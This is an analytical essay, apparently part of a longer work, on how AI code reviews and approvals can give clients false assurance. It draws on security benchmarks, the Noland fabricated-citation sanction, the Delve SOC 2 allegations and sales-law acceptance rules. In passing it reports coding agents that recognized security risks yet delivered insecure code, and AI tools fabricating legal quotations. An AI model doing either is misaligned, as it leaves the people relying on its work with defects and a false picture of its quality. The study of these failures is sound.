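*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real security flaws. The instructions, like a request a client might make, described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked separately whether the code worked and whether it was secure. The code worked in 74 to 91 percent of tasks, depending on the agent. Claude Fable 5 produced code that was both working and secure more often than any other agent, but in only 25 percent of tasks. For every agent, then, roughly two-thirds or more of the working solutions failed the security tests.

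These tasks are harder than ordinary programming. The researchers started from code where someone had already made a security mistake, and for most tasks they favored flaws that had needed large repairs. The figures show how little a functional test can reveal about security, but they don't mean that two-thirds of all working AI-written programs are insecure.

A year earlier, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar test on 186 tasks from open-source projects. The best combination of model and agent software, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code in 57 percent of tasks and secure code in 11.8 percent. About four in five of its working solutions had a vulnerability. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so comparing them doesn't give an exact rate of progress, but most working solutions failed on security in both.

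Agents do much better on short exercises when someone brings up security. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a system that looks up weaknesses relevant to a task and writes security tests before the model starts coding. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the system produced working, secure code in 92 percent of attempts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored about 6 percent lower using the same model and a prompt about security. Current models can therefore avoid many security mistakes, but someone who asks only for a working feature may still get code that contains them.

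Software already in use has similar problems. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined publicly available applications whose makers had described what they wanted and left an agent to write the code. It found at least one vulnerability in 91 percent of them and rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. Agents often recognized a security risk and delivered insecure code anyway. Presumably the people who released these applications had tried them and thought they were good enough.

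### Why working code is convincing

When a feature works, its user can see the result every time. When a program lacks a protection, nothing happens until somebody attacks it.

In the Gemini study, more than 90 percent of the freelancers' programs in each group failed to protect users against forged requests. In these attacks, a malicious website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a command the visitor never intended, such as deleting their saved links. Only four participants reported doing anything to prevent this, and nobody described it as a difficulty, because people didn't know the weakness was there.

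An AI assistant could raise developers' confidence in the security of their programs just by helping more of the programs work. Suppose developers are on average 80 percent sure that a working program is secure and 30 percent sure about one that doesn't work. If ten of 22 programs work, as they did without Copilot on the Gmail task, average confidence is 53 percent. If 20 of 22 work, it is 75 percent. Confidence rises even though every program is insecure in both cases. It would rise just as much if the assistant had also introduced a new weakness that nobody noticed.

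The actual ratings differed in the direction this predicts, but by less. On the Gmail task, 17 of 22 developers with Copilot agreed that their program was secure, compared with 14 of 22 without it. On the encrypted connection task, where every program worked, 14 of 22 developers with Copilot agreed, compared with 17 of 22 without it. People may judge security partly by whether the code runs, but differences of three people could easily be chance.

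This explanation fits the Stanford experiment less well. On the encryption task, only 67 percent of assisted answers worked correctly, compared with 79 percent of unassisted answers, yet the assisted group was more confident. The look of the assistant's code may have convinced them. One participant trusted it because "it used library functions". Another, who was weak in JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did".

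Judging code by how tidy it looks used to be sensible, because a person who writes a tidy encryption function with the right technical terms has usually learned something about encryption. A language model can write equally tidy code with or without the necessary protection, so tidiness is now much weaker evidence that the code's author understood the problem.

### Accepting suggestions and trusting them

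People may also question an AI's suggestions less than a colleague's. Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with 19 students who had programming experience. Twelve worked in pairs, and seven worked with Copilot. The Copilot users were more likely to accept suggestions without evaluating them critically, because they assumed the code would work. The pairs asked more critical questions and examined each other's contributions more carefully.

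Sven Apel, the professor who led the research, attributes the difference to complacency, which may also explain why people inspect work less carefully after a machine has checked it. But the groups were tiny, and a human partner differs from an assistant in other ways. Two students working together expect to discuss their work, and each can raise objections without being asked. The study is modest evidence that people question AI suggestions less, but it doesn't show that less questioning led to more defects.

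People who say they distrust AI don't necessarily check its work. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions held in 2023, in which 21 computer science students were asked to store passwords for a registration page. In interviews, 14 of them said they didn't trust security suggestions from AI, but only two of the 21 checked each piece of code before using it. ChatGPT recommended to one student a way to protect the passwords, along with several steps for making the page work, and the student adopted everything except the protection.

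Many of these students would have scored as skeptics on a questionnaire. The ratings in all these studies should therefore be read with caution, because a person's stated confidence may not predict how much they check. An operations manager could tell her colleagues that she doesn't trust AI approvals and still run only a few test invoices.

Explicit requests for security seem to help more than general wariness. In a second experiment by Yardim and colleagues, with 80 freelancers, telling participants to store passwords securely significantly improved the results, including for those also told to use AI. Developers often don't make such requests. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security in their prompts to Copilot, and five others used security-related wording copied from the task description.

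### From programmers to clients

The wholesaler's module had an accounting fault rather than a security flaw, but the fault was just as hard to see in normal use. The operations manager ran test invoices in May, and they came out right. Her tests were good evidence that the module could produce an invoice, but they couldn't show how it would handle a December return in January, because the faulty code gave the same results as correct code would have on every invoice she tried.

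She then read that every change had passed AI review. If the AI reviewer, like her tests, had considered only returns within one financial year, it would have missed the same fault. She might still naturally have taken its approval and her tests as two signs that the module was sound. Her confidence could have grown with each successful invoice while the chance of a double credit in January stayed the same.

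This reasoning goes beyond the experiments. The programmers were judging code they had written with AI help, not work that somebody else had delivered and an AI had approved. People may be proud of code they have spent an hour on, or reluctant to admit that it is insecure, but a client has neither motive. A client may also be suspicious of a supplier who wants to be paid. On the other hand, most of the programmers could read the code and still overrated it, while the operations manager couldn't read it at all.

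An approval also differs from fluent code or a passed test because the AI reviewer is supposed to have looked for defects. If it looked for the right ones, the client should become more confident. Mousavi and colleagues came closest to testing this. They took the saved Copilot conversations of 38 developers and asked Copilot to review the code and improve its security. For the encrypted connection, Copilot corrected an outdated or unspecified security standard in 13 of 14 cases. For the Gmail program, it gave sensible advice about storing passwords and access keys but never mentioned three other protections that every developer had left out. A client told only that the program had been through an AI security review could not have known that those three were missing.

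## How an approval reaches the client without its limits

The wholesaler's operations manager read a one-sentence summary of several months of reviews, which said that every change had passed AI review. The sentence was true, but it left out facts that the software firm could have looked up and that would have affected how much she relied on it.

### One sentence for 140 reviews

Suppose the billing module required 140 pull requests. The firm's records might show that the AI reviewer checked 110 of them at its lowest effort level, skipped files in 12, and left 60 comments that developers dismissed without changing the code. Many of those comments were probably wrong or trivial, but a few may have described real defects, as did some of the comments Claude Haiku 5.5 left on changes it accepted. The firm can read the dismissed comments, but the client sees only the approval.

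These facts can disappear without anyone lying. The senior engineer tells the project manager that the reviews are done. The project manager tells the account manager, who writes the cover note, and each of them leaves out what the next person doesn't seem to need. The operations manager may then tell her finance director that somebody has checked the module, without mentioning AI.

The word "every" also makes the sentence sound stronger than it is. If each approved change has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious defect, and the chances are independent, the probability that all 140 are sound is:

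0.99¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.24

The module would then have about a three in four chance of containing at least one serious defect, even though each approval was 99 percent reliable. An AI reviewer that judges changes one at a time may also never compare the finished module with what the wholesaler asked for.

Sending the client all 140 records wouldn't help much, because she can't read code. But the firm could have included the limits in a short note: "An AI reviewer checked each change separately, mostly at its lowest setting. Our own tests covered returns within one financial year." The second sentence might have prompted her to ask about January. The firm had little reason to volunteer these limits, though, especially if a competitor would report only that everything had passed.

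### Paying for approval

Economists call something a "credence good" if the buyer can't easily judge its quality even after using it, as with a car repair. Custom software is partly a credence good. The wholesaler used the module for eight months before anything went wrong, and it would never have learned about a security hole that no attacker found.

Suppose the contract releases the final payment once the AI reviewer has approved every change. The firm has to fix whatever the reviewer flags or it won't get paid. It could also spend $3,000 on a year-end test, but the reviewer has already approved the returns code, so the test wouldn't help the firm get paid.

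Say the test would lower the chance of a serious defect from 14 percent to 4 percent, and such a defect would cost the wholesaler $50,000. The test would save the wholesaler $5,000 on average, which is more than the $3,000 it costs. If one company owned both businesses, it would run the test. But if the firm bears none of the loss, it would only lose $3,000 by running the test.

The firm also has a reason to prefer a lenient reviewer, or to resubmit rejected work until it passes, because either one gets the firm paid sooner.

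Competition doesn't necessarily fix this. A firm that runs the test sends the same cover note as one that doesn't, so it can't easily charge $3,000 more. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars have less reason to sell. Suppliers who do extra checking may likewise have to drop it or lose work to cheaper rivals.

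### When reputation corrects the problem

The firm may still run the test if it wants the wholesaler's business in future. Let d be the amount by which the test lowers the chance of a defect, t the chance that the client notices such a defect and blames the supplier, V the profit the supplier expects from the client's future business, and k the cost of the test. If the client leaves whenever it blames the supplier, the test pays for itself when:

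d·t·V > k

With d at 0.10, t at 0.5 and k at $3,000, the wholesaler's future business has to bring more than $60,000 in profit. An agency that expects $200,000 from the wholesaler would gain $10,000 on average from a $3,000 test, while a contractor who expects no more work from the wholesaler would gain nothing.

The value of t matters as much as V. Clients notice a crash on the first day and know whom to call. They may not notice a wrong credit for months, and by then another contractor may have changed the code. If t falls to 0.1, the test pays only if the future business is worth more than $300,000. Reputation therefore gives suppliers the least reason to fix the defects that are hardest for clients to see, many of which are also hard for an AI reviewer to see.

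Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that reputation leads a seller to keep quality up only if the future profit from honest dealing exceeds what it could gain by cutting corners now. If price competition pushes fees down to cost, that future profit is close to zero, and the supplier loses very little when a client leaves.

This model leaves out a lot. Engineers often take pride in their work, clients warn one another about bad suppliers, and a contract can make the supplier pay for later repairs. A better AI reviewer would also catch more of the defects that used to be invisible, giving the supplier a reason to fix them. The theory is well established, but nobody seems to have tested it on suppliers who use AI approvals. The nearest evidence comes from security audits, where the buyer also sees a short verdict on work it can't inspect.

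### *Noland v. Land of the Free*

A supplier can also leave out the limits of an AI check because he doesn't understand them. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent in Los Angeles, sued the owners of two properties over her pay and the way her job ended. She lost without a trial and appealed. APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), a compilation of legal guidance, reproduces the California Court of Appeal's opinion of 12 September 2025.

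Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told the court that he had written first drafts of the briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and run the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He then filed the enhanced briefs without reading them. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated, and the reply brief contained many more fabrications.

Most of the cases were real, which made the fabrications harder to spot. One passage, supposedly from *Schimmel v. Levin*, explained why a party shouldn't repeatedly ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. *Schimmel* is a real decision, but it never mentions summary judgment. A checker who confirmed only that the case existed would have approved the citation, but the judges read the cases and discovered the problem.

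In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon names Claude, Gemini and Grok as the checkers and concludes that "AI cannot verify AI". Mixon is a managing attorney at the court that decided the case, but this conclusion is too strong. The tests on scientific papers showed that AI systems can miss the same error, but checking a quotation against the published decision is fairly mechanical for a system that can look it up. The opinion doesn't record whether these platforms could do that, what they reported, or what Mostafavi asked them to check, which may have been little more than proofreading.

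The court held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a filing, whether it came from AI or anywhere else, just as a lawyer would check a clerk's work. It did not object to lawyers using AI. A judge who receives a signed brief expects somebody to have read and verified its citations. Mostafavi did not say in his briefs that he had not read the final text.

The opposing lawyers had a strong motive to find mistakes, yet they apparently noticed the fabrications only when the court raised them. The court ordered Mostafavi to pay the court $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's attorney fees. WisBlawg (2025), a University of Wisconsin law library blog, points out that one reason was the opposing lawyers' failure to alert the court to the fabrications. They had also failed to document their fees.

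### What the errors cost the client

Noland's appeal would have failed even with accurate quotations, so the opinion doesn't support blaming her loss on the failed AI check. The court considered her arguments anyway and found them meritless. Her main argument was that the trial court had no power to consider a second request for summary judgment, a position the California Supreme Court had rejected in 2005. On other points, her briefs identified no evidence or no legal authority.

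But the briefs did put her at risk. The court said the fabrications would have justified striking the opening brief or dismissing the appeal. It did neither, partly because nothing indicated that she knew about them. If her case had been stronger and the court less lenient, she could have lost a good argument because of a check she didn't know about.

A proper check might also have shown her lawyer how weak the appeal was. The opinion cites another court's observation that AI tools are more likely to invent authorities when few or no real ones support the user's argument. If he had looked for the quotations and couldn't find them, he would have had a reason to reconsider the argument and could have told his client before she spent more on it, though it's unclear whether either of them would have dropped the appeal.

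Noland's lawyer was the one with false assurance. Noland herself does not seem to have known about the AI checks, so the case isn't an example of a client trusting an AI approval. The opinion also doesn't show that the checks caused the lawyer to skip reading the briefs, since he might have filed them unread anyway.

Invented cases got further in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia appeal that APTA also reproduces. A trial court's order refusing to reopen a divorce cited two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases earlier and appears to have drafted the order. The appeals court didn't determine how the cases got there but noted signs of generative AI in the lawyer's filings. No AI reviewer seems to have played a part. But once the trial court issued the order, the invented cases had a court's authority behind them, and the wife had to win an appeal to get a new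 hearing.

### Security reports and automated evidence

Many companies won't give a software supplier access to their data until it shows them a SOC 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and the controls are safeguards such as access rules and backups. A firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) examines whether the supplier's safeguards are suitable and work as described, then issues the report. The firm follows standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

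A good SOC 2 report contains much more information than "passed AI review" does. According to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), in the AICPA's magazine Journal of Accountancy, the report should be detailed enough for a customer to assess the risk of using the supplier. It is meant only for readers who know enough about the supplier's system to understand it. But a customer can still file the report without reading past the opinion. The AICPA has to remind people that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, a point that the magazine's podcast covers in *The Risks of Quick-Turn SOC Engagements and What CPAs Should Know* (2026).

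Much of the evidence behind these reports now comes from software. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes tools that connect to a company's cloud services, collect evidence automatically and monitor its systems. This saves staff from preparing dozens of screenshots and can give the auditor a fuller picture than a few samples would. But software checks some controls better than others. It can easily confirm that a password rule is switched on, but not that a manager thought about who should have access to customer records.

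Most companies that sell these tools are not CPA firms, so they can't issue the auditor's opinion. Some offer what Linford & Co's *AICPA FAQs on SOC 2 Automation Tools* calls "bundled audits", in which an affiliated audit firm uses the tool and charges a low price. Linford & Co is an audit firm that competes with these bundles, but the concern dates back to at least June 2021, when the AICPA published guidance on the tools.

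### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sold this kind of software and promised to make companies compliant in days using AI agents. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients accused it of fraud in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). The writer alleged that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms signed the resulting reports without real testing. The allegations rest partly on reports from a leaked spreadsheet. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* states that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, but it is a secondary account that takes the accusers' side.

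The allegation most relevant to buyers concerns trust pages, where a company lists its security measures for customers. DeepDelver says that Delve let the writer's employer publish a fully filled-in page before it had done any work. The page allegedly listed a penetration test (an authorized attempt to break in) and data recovery exercises that never took place. The employer used the page to close deals, and the page had not changed by the end of the process.

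DeepDelver also alleges that the product contained hardly any AI and that clients clicked through ready-made forms, including minutes of board meetings that had never happened. If so, the affair would show that a supplier can use the reputation of AI to explain why a check was so quick and cheap, but not how many defects AI reviewers miss. The writer's employer was first offered a price of $15,000 and ended up with one of $6,000 that included a second security standard.

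According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, the accusers wrote that Delve was designed to make its clients "complicit without their knowledge". But by DeepDelver's own account, the writer's employer, a Delve client, knew that the ready-made policies misdescribed its security and adopted them anyway because it didn't have time to rewrite them. So some of the companies that passed a misleading approval to their customers may have had a fair idea of its limits.

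Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to misleading claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and that only they issue final reports and opinions. It also says that customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network, and that some standard wording is normal in this kind of work. Delve's founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the accusations a coordinated smear campaign. Kaushik said the anonymous posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

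Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, removed the company, though Kocalar described this as "parting ways". *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, a summary of the company's later statements, reports that Delve stopped all automation that interacts with audits, began rebuilding its network of auditors, and offered active customers free new audits and penetration tests. These steps are compatible with the accusations, but a company that had done nothing wrong might also take them to reassure its customers.

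Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced they were moving to rival platforms. WeMoral mentions a class action. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

### What the buyers relied on

Delve's clients paid for the reports, but the clients' customers relied on them. A hospital that bought software from one of these clients would typically have seen a trust page or a report and assumed that an independent auditor had tested the safeguards. The hospital had no dealings with Delve and may never have heard of it. If the allegations are true, it relied on tests that nobody had carried out. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may also face legal liability.

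An approval is worth less if the auditor fabricated it, as alleged, than if an honest check missed things. If 20 percent of suppliers have a serious security gap, an honest auditor who catches half of them and approves everyone else lowers the share among approved suppliers to 11 percent, while an auditor who signs everything leaves it at 20 percent. The hospital might receive the same kind of document from either auditor.

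An honest miss and a made-up test also call for different responses when the hospital finds a defect. If an honest auditor missed one gap, the hospital has some reason to doubt that auditor's other reports, but most of their findings probably still hold. If an auditor made up a test, the hospital can't rely on anything that auditor signed. A better AI model could help an honest auditor find more gaps, but it wouldn't help a client whose auditor never intended to look.

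DeepDelver also says that Delve's staff told the writer's employer that the company had never failed an audit. An audit that nobody can fail provides no information, though buyers might find the record reassuring. But a perfect record doesn't prove fraud, because an auditor can report problems early and give the company time to fix them before issuing the final report, just as the software firm fixed what its AI reviewer had flagged. A buyer would need to know how many problems the auditors had found before the final report.

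### Warnings from the accounting profession

The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, had raised similar concerns in February, a month before the allegations against Delve, without naming any company. CPAs told the magazine that vendors were promising SOC 2 reports within weeks or even hours, and that small audit firms in the vendors' networks could be signing large numbers of them. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said of some firms' reports that "you can compare any five" and find only the client's logo different. A rushed auditor may also take the client's word for things that need testing.

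These warnings match the model of hidden quality quite well. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, said that mid-sized firms face intense pressure on fees and have to explain to clients why a thorough examination is worth more. That is hard to do when a cheap report meets the same contract requirement. Jeff Krull of the accounting firm Baker Tilly pointed out that people share one bad report on social media even if there are 100 good ones. If buyers then trust every SOC 2 report less, careful firms suffer part of the harm that careless firms cause, so each firm has less to lose by being careless.

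The people giving these warnings mostly work for traditional audit firms, which lose business to the cheaper reports. The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and accessible to more companies, and the CPAs agree that automatic evidence collection is useful. The articles report professional opinion and don't measure how many reports are poor.

The ethics guidance that followed in April is more specific about how a vendor can influence an auditor. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists contract terms that may threaten an auditor's independence:

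- The vendor supplies most of the auditor's clients, or demands an exclusive relationship.
- It sets the examination fee or can change it without the auditor's agreement.
- It imposes a deadline without regard to how much evidence the auditor needs.
- It charges the auditor for access to that evidence.

Some contracts forbid the auditor and the vendor from disparaging each other, which could stop the auditor from telling the client about a problem with the vendor's tool. The guidance also warns that the profession's rules may prohibit advertisements promising a "100% pass rate". An auditor who can't remove a serious threat to independence should turn down the work.

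A software supplier that runs its own AI reviewer has even more control, since it sets up the whole review and decides which comments to dismiss. The AI reviewer has no professional license to lose, and it can't turn down the job if the supplier gives it too little time or withholds the requirements.

In May the AICPA told its peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, to look for copied audits. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that an audit must respond to the particular risks of the company being examined. If a firm's audits all have the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, they don't conform to professional standards. This is relevant to Delve's defense that standardization is normal. Two reports can reasonably share a definition of encryption or a description of the standard, but a payroll processor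 and a medical transcription service shouldn't need exactly the same tests. Identical testing is therefore stronger evidence than identical wording that no real examination took place.

The guidance says that one audit file is often not enough to reveal the problem. Where the risk seems high, a peer reviewer may select about five audits led by different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by the law firm Jackson Lewis, advises buyers not to treat a SOC 2 report as a box to check. But even a buyer who reads its supplier's report carefully may find nothing wrong, because a copied report can look convincing on its own. The wholesaler likewise had one cover note and no way to know whether the firm sent the same sentence to all its clients.

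## How acceptance leaves the client with the cost

The operations manager signed the acceptance form in May, eight months before the module first credited a return twice. Her signature ended the wholesaler's right to refuse the work and started several deadlines. It also meant that in a later dispute the wholesaler would probably have to prove the module was defective.

### What changes at acceptance

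Sales law sets out most clearly what a buyer gives up, so we will assume for now that it covers the module. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that nearly every state has adopted, governs sales of goods in the United States.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-606* lists three ways to accept goods. A buyer can tell the seller, after a reasonable opportunity to inspect, that the goods conform or that it will keep them anyway. It can also accept by failing to reject them properly, or by doing something inconsistent with the seller's ownership, such as reselling them. The operations manager told the firm that the module conformed. Even without that statement, the wholesaler would probably have accepted the module by saying nothing and using it to send invoices.

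Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Effect of acceptance; notice of breach; burden of establishing breach after acceptance*, a buyer who accepts goods must pay the contract price and can no longer reject them. If the buyer later claims a breach, the buyer has to prove it. The buyer also loses every remedy unless it notifies the seller within a reasonable time after it discovers the breach or should have discovered it. But acceptance doesn't by itself take away the buyer's other remedies, so a buyer who gives notice in time can still claim damages for a defect it missed.

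According to the official comments, the notice only has to tell the seller that there is still a problem with the transaction. The words "should have discovered" are a greater risk to the buyer. If the double credits appeared on a January statement that nobody at the wholesaler read until June, the firm could argue that the time for notice began in January.

Section 2-608, in the Hawaii State Legislature's text, lets a buyer revoke its acceptance if a defect substantially reduces the value of the goods to the buyer and the buyer didn't know of the defect when it accepted them. The buyer must also have had a good reason for accepting, either because the defect was hard to discover or because the seller's assurances persuaded it. A buyer who revokes acceptance has the same rights as one who rejected the goods at the start, and can also claim damages.

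Many countries apply the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) to international sales. Article 38 requires the buyer to examine the goods, or have someone examine them, as soon as is practicable. Article 39 requires the buyer to notify the seller of a defect within a reasonable time after the buyer discovered it or should have discovered it, and normally within two years of delivery. According to the UN trade law commission's digest of court decisions (UNCITRAL, 2016), a buyer who misses these deadlines generally loses all remedies, including repair, damages and a lower price.

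Courts can apply this rule harshly. In a 2006 case from Aschaffenburg, Germany, a buyer that accepted a large delivery without examining it lost its rights, even though a proper check of samples might not have found the defect (UNCITRAL 2016, chapter on Article 38). Courts are more lenient when a reasonable examination could not have revealed the problem. One court counted the time for examining a grinding machine for a hidden fault from when the machine broke down, about three weeks after delivery.

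German domestic law is at least as strict. When both parties are businesses, Section 377 of the Commercial Code requires the buyer to inspect the goods without undue delay, as far as the ordinary course of business allows, and to report any defect just as promptly. Otherwise, the law treats the buyer as having approved the goods, except for defects that the inspection could not have revealed. The buyer must report those as soon as it finds them.

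ADVANT Beiten's *The obligation to complain under Section 377 of the German Commercial Code* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that buyers must usually make an initial spot check within one working day. They may have several days for technically complex products, or about a week in exceptional cases. They must also prove that they inspected in time and that a hidden defect was undetectable. English law is milder, according to Max-EuP's *Notification Requirement (Commercial Sales)* (2012), because buyers must notify the seller of a defect only if they want to rescind the contract.

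Under the German rule, the wholesaler's claim would depend on whether the fault was a latent defect. If a proper inspection in May would have tested a return across the year end, the wholesaler lost its claim more than seven months before the fault caused any loss. If not, it could still claim, provided it reported the double credits as soon as it found them in January.

### Custom software and services

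These rules cover goods, and custom software doesn't fit that category well. American courts usually ask whether goods or services predominate in a mixed contract, and they have disagreed about custom software. The CISG excludes contracts in which labor or other services make up most of the supplier's obligations. Section 377 extends to movable things the seller has yet to make, but lawyers can argue about whether code sent over the internet is a movable thing. A financial analysis or a draft contract is nearly always a service.

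When sales law doesn't apply, the parties' contract governs, along with the general law of contracts. German law has rules for contracts to produce a particular result, which often cover custom software. In the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation of the Civil Code, the customer pays on acceptance, and the contractor bears the risk until then. If the contractor finishes the work and sets a reasonable deadline for acceptance, the work counts as accepted unless the customer refuses it before the deadline and names at least one defect. A customer who has seen only an AI approval may not know of any defect to name.

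But unlike section 377, these rules don't require immediate inspection. A customer who knows of a defect when it accepts the work must expressly reserve its rights, or it loses most of them. A customer who doesn't know of the defect can still demand repair, pay someone else to fix it if the contractor fails to, reduce the price or claim damages. Most of these claims expire two years after acceptance if the work is manufacturing a thing, but the ordinary limitation period applies to some other work.

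If section 377 applies, the wholesaler could lose its whole claim because it didn't run a year-end test in May. If the rules on producing a result apply instead, that omission would matter much less, and in January the wholesaler would still have more than a year to claim.

In contracts for professional services, suppliers often promise reasonable care rather than a particular result. The client then has to show that the supplier was careless, and a defect in the work may not be enough to prove it. An AI approval could help the supplier, which would argue that careful firms run this kind of check. The client could reply that a careful firm would also have read the comments, used a higher effort level or tested the obvious cases. The supplier's argument might fail, since the court in *Noland* held that a lawyer must verify citations personally.

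### Whether an AI check counts as the client's examination

The UCC distinguishes between examining goods before making a contract and inspecting them after delivery. Section 2-316(3)(b), in the Massachusetts Legislature's text, covers only the earlier examination. If a buyer has examined the goods as fully as it wanted before agreeing to buy them, or refused to examine them, it has no implied warranty for defects that the examination ought to have revealed. (An implied warranty is a promise about quality that the law adds to a contract.)

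The wholesaler ordered a module that didn't exist yet, so it had nothing to examine before it signed the contract. But a client choosing a finished software package could run an AI reviewer on a trial version before buying. The supplier might then argue that the client gave up its protection against every defect the reviewer should have found.

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* gives both the supplier and the client an argument. When a buyer examines goods, the defects it takes the risk of depend on its skill and the normal way of examining such goods. A professional takes the risk of defects that a professional ought to notice, and a layperson only of those that a layperson would notice. A supplier could argue that a client with a good AI reviewer is closer to a professional. The client could answer that it had no source code, and that under the comments a simple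 examination doesn't shift the risk of latent defects to the buyer. The comments also explain that a buyer has "refused to examine" available goods only if the seller demanded a full examination.

After delivery, the client's own AI check probably counts as an examination. Article 38 of the CISG lets buyers have others examine the goods, and courts have accepted examinations by employees, customers and outside experts. UNCITRAL cites decisions requiring a "thorough and professional" examination but not an expensive one, which would favor a cheap tool that reads every line. However, the buyer remains responsible for examinations by others. If the AI reviewer misses something that a reasonable examination would have found, the client bears the consequences.

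Section 377 leads to a similar result. ADVANT Beiten explain that the standard is what a properly organized buyer would have checked, regardless of what this buyer did. A client who relied on an AI approval could therefore lose a claim over a recognizable defect, just like a client who checked nothing. Both would keep their claim over a defect that no reasonable inspection would have revealed.

Better AI reviewers could raise this standard. If most businesses start running a cheap AI check on delivered code, a court might decide that any properly organized buyer would run one. Defects that these checks usually find would then count as recognizable, and clients that hadn't run one could lose claims they would have kept a few years earlier. A client without the source code would have a good defense, but one that received the code and never checked it might not.

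A supplier's AI check is harder to treat as the client's examination. The most helpful ruling for clients, summarized by UNCITRAL, is a 2012 Austrian Supreme Court decision about seat belts. The seller regularly tested the strength of every belt and prepared test records for the buyer. The court held that in a longstanding business relationship the buyer could rely on those tests, at least if it also examined some belts itself. In the Aschaffenburg case, by contrast, the court found that the buyer did not satisfy Article 38 by relying on the seller's sales manager to supply goods like those it had bought before.

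The wholesaler's position is between the two. The operations manager tried a few invoices, just as the seat-belt buyer examined a few belts, and the firm had reviewed every change. But she received one sentence instead of test records, and an AI reviewer's approval is an opinion on whether code is ready, whereas a strength test measures the property that matters in a seat belt. If the firm had sent the review records and the two companies had worked together for years without trouble, the wholesaler would have a better case.

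Asking for more records could also create more work for the client. CISG-online's *Method of examination (Art. 38)* lists a 2015 French decision under which a buyer may have to examine goods more closely if the accompanying certificates show irregularities. A review record with 12 skipped files might be such an irregularity. The page also lists a German decision that requires a detailed examination when defective goods are likely to cause large further losses, as a defective billing system might. In a third case, about an Andy Warhol print, an Austrian court did not expect a buyer without art-trade expertise to examine the work as a dealer would.

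None of these cases involved AI, and no court appears to have decided whether an AI review counts as a buyer's examination. The analogies suggest that courts would care more about what a reasonable check would have found than about whether a person or a machine did the checking.

### Whether "passed AI review" keeps remedies open

The cover note might help the wholesaler revoke its acceptance under the UCC, since section 2-608 protects buyers who accepted because of the seller's assurances. According to the official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes, assurances matter because they lead the buyer to delay looking for defects. They can arise from explicit statements, the circumstances or the contract, and the seller may have made them in good faith.

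The wholesaler could argue that the note had this effect. The firm sent it with the delivery to a manager who couldn't read code, and the only natural reason to mention the review was to reassure her. She stopped testing after a few invoices partly because of the note.

The firm would answer that it described a process and did not promise that the module was free of defects. Everything in the note was true. The wholesaler could have asked what the review covered, and a business that signs without asking may have been unreasonable to rely on the note. The firm's argument would be weaker if the note had also said that the module was therefore ready for use. No reported decision seems to settle this question for AI approvals.

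The wholesaler may not need to win this argument, since section 2-608 also protects buyers who accepted because the defect was hard to discover. A fault that appears only after the financial year ends could well qualify. Revocation is also of limited use after eight months, when the wholesaler mainly wants compensation for the credits. It would seek that compensation as damages for breach of warranty, which can include consequential losses "in a proper case" under section 2-714 in the Hawaii State Legislature's text.

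A statement about AI review can also become a contractual promise. Suppose the firm's original proposal had promised that an AI reviewer would check every file, and the reviewer had skipped the file with the faulty date condition. The firm would have broken its promise, but courts would usually still require the wholesaler to prove that checking the file would more likely than not have prevented its loss. The wholesaler would struggle to prove that if the AI reviewer catches only 40 percent of defects. It would have a much better argument if the rate were 72 percent, although the rate for this kind of defect could be lower.

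The review record could matter most if it shows that the supplier knew about the defect. Under Article 40 of the CISG, also covered in UNCITRAL's digest, a seller can't rely on the buyer's failure to examine the goods or give notice if the seller knew the relevant facts, or could not have been unaware of them, and didn't disclose them. Suppose one of the 60 comments the firm's developers dismissed had read "this check ignores credits from the previous year". The wholesaler would argue that the firm could not have been unaware of the problem, and the firm would reply that its developer honestly mistook the comment for another false alarm.

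Germany's section 377 is harder to satisfy because the seller must have fraudulently concealed the defect. A developer who thought the comment was wrong probably hasn't done that. The client would also have to obtain the comment, which is in the supplier's records.

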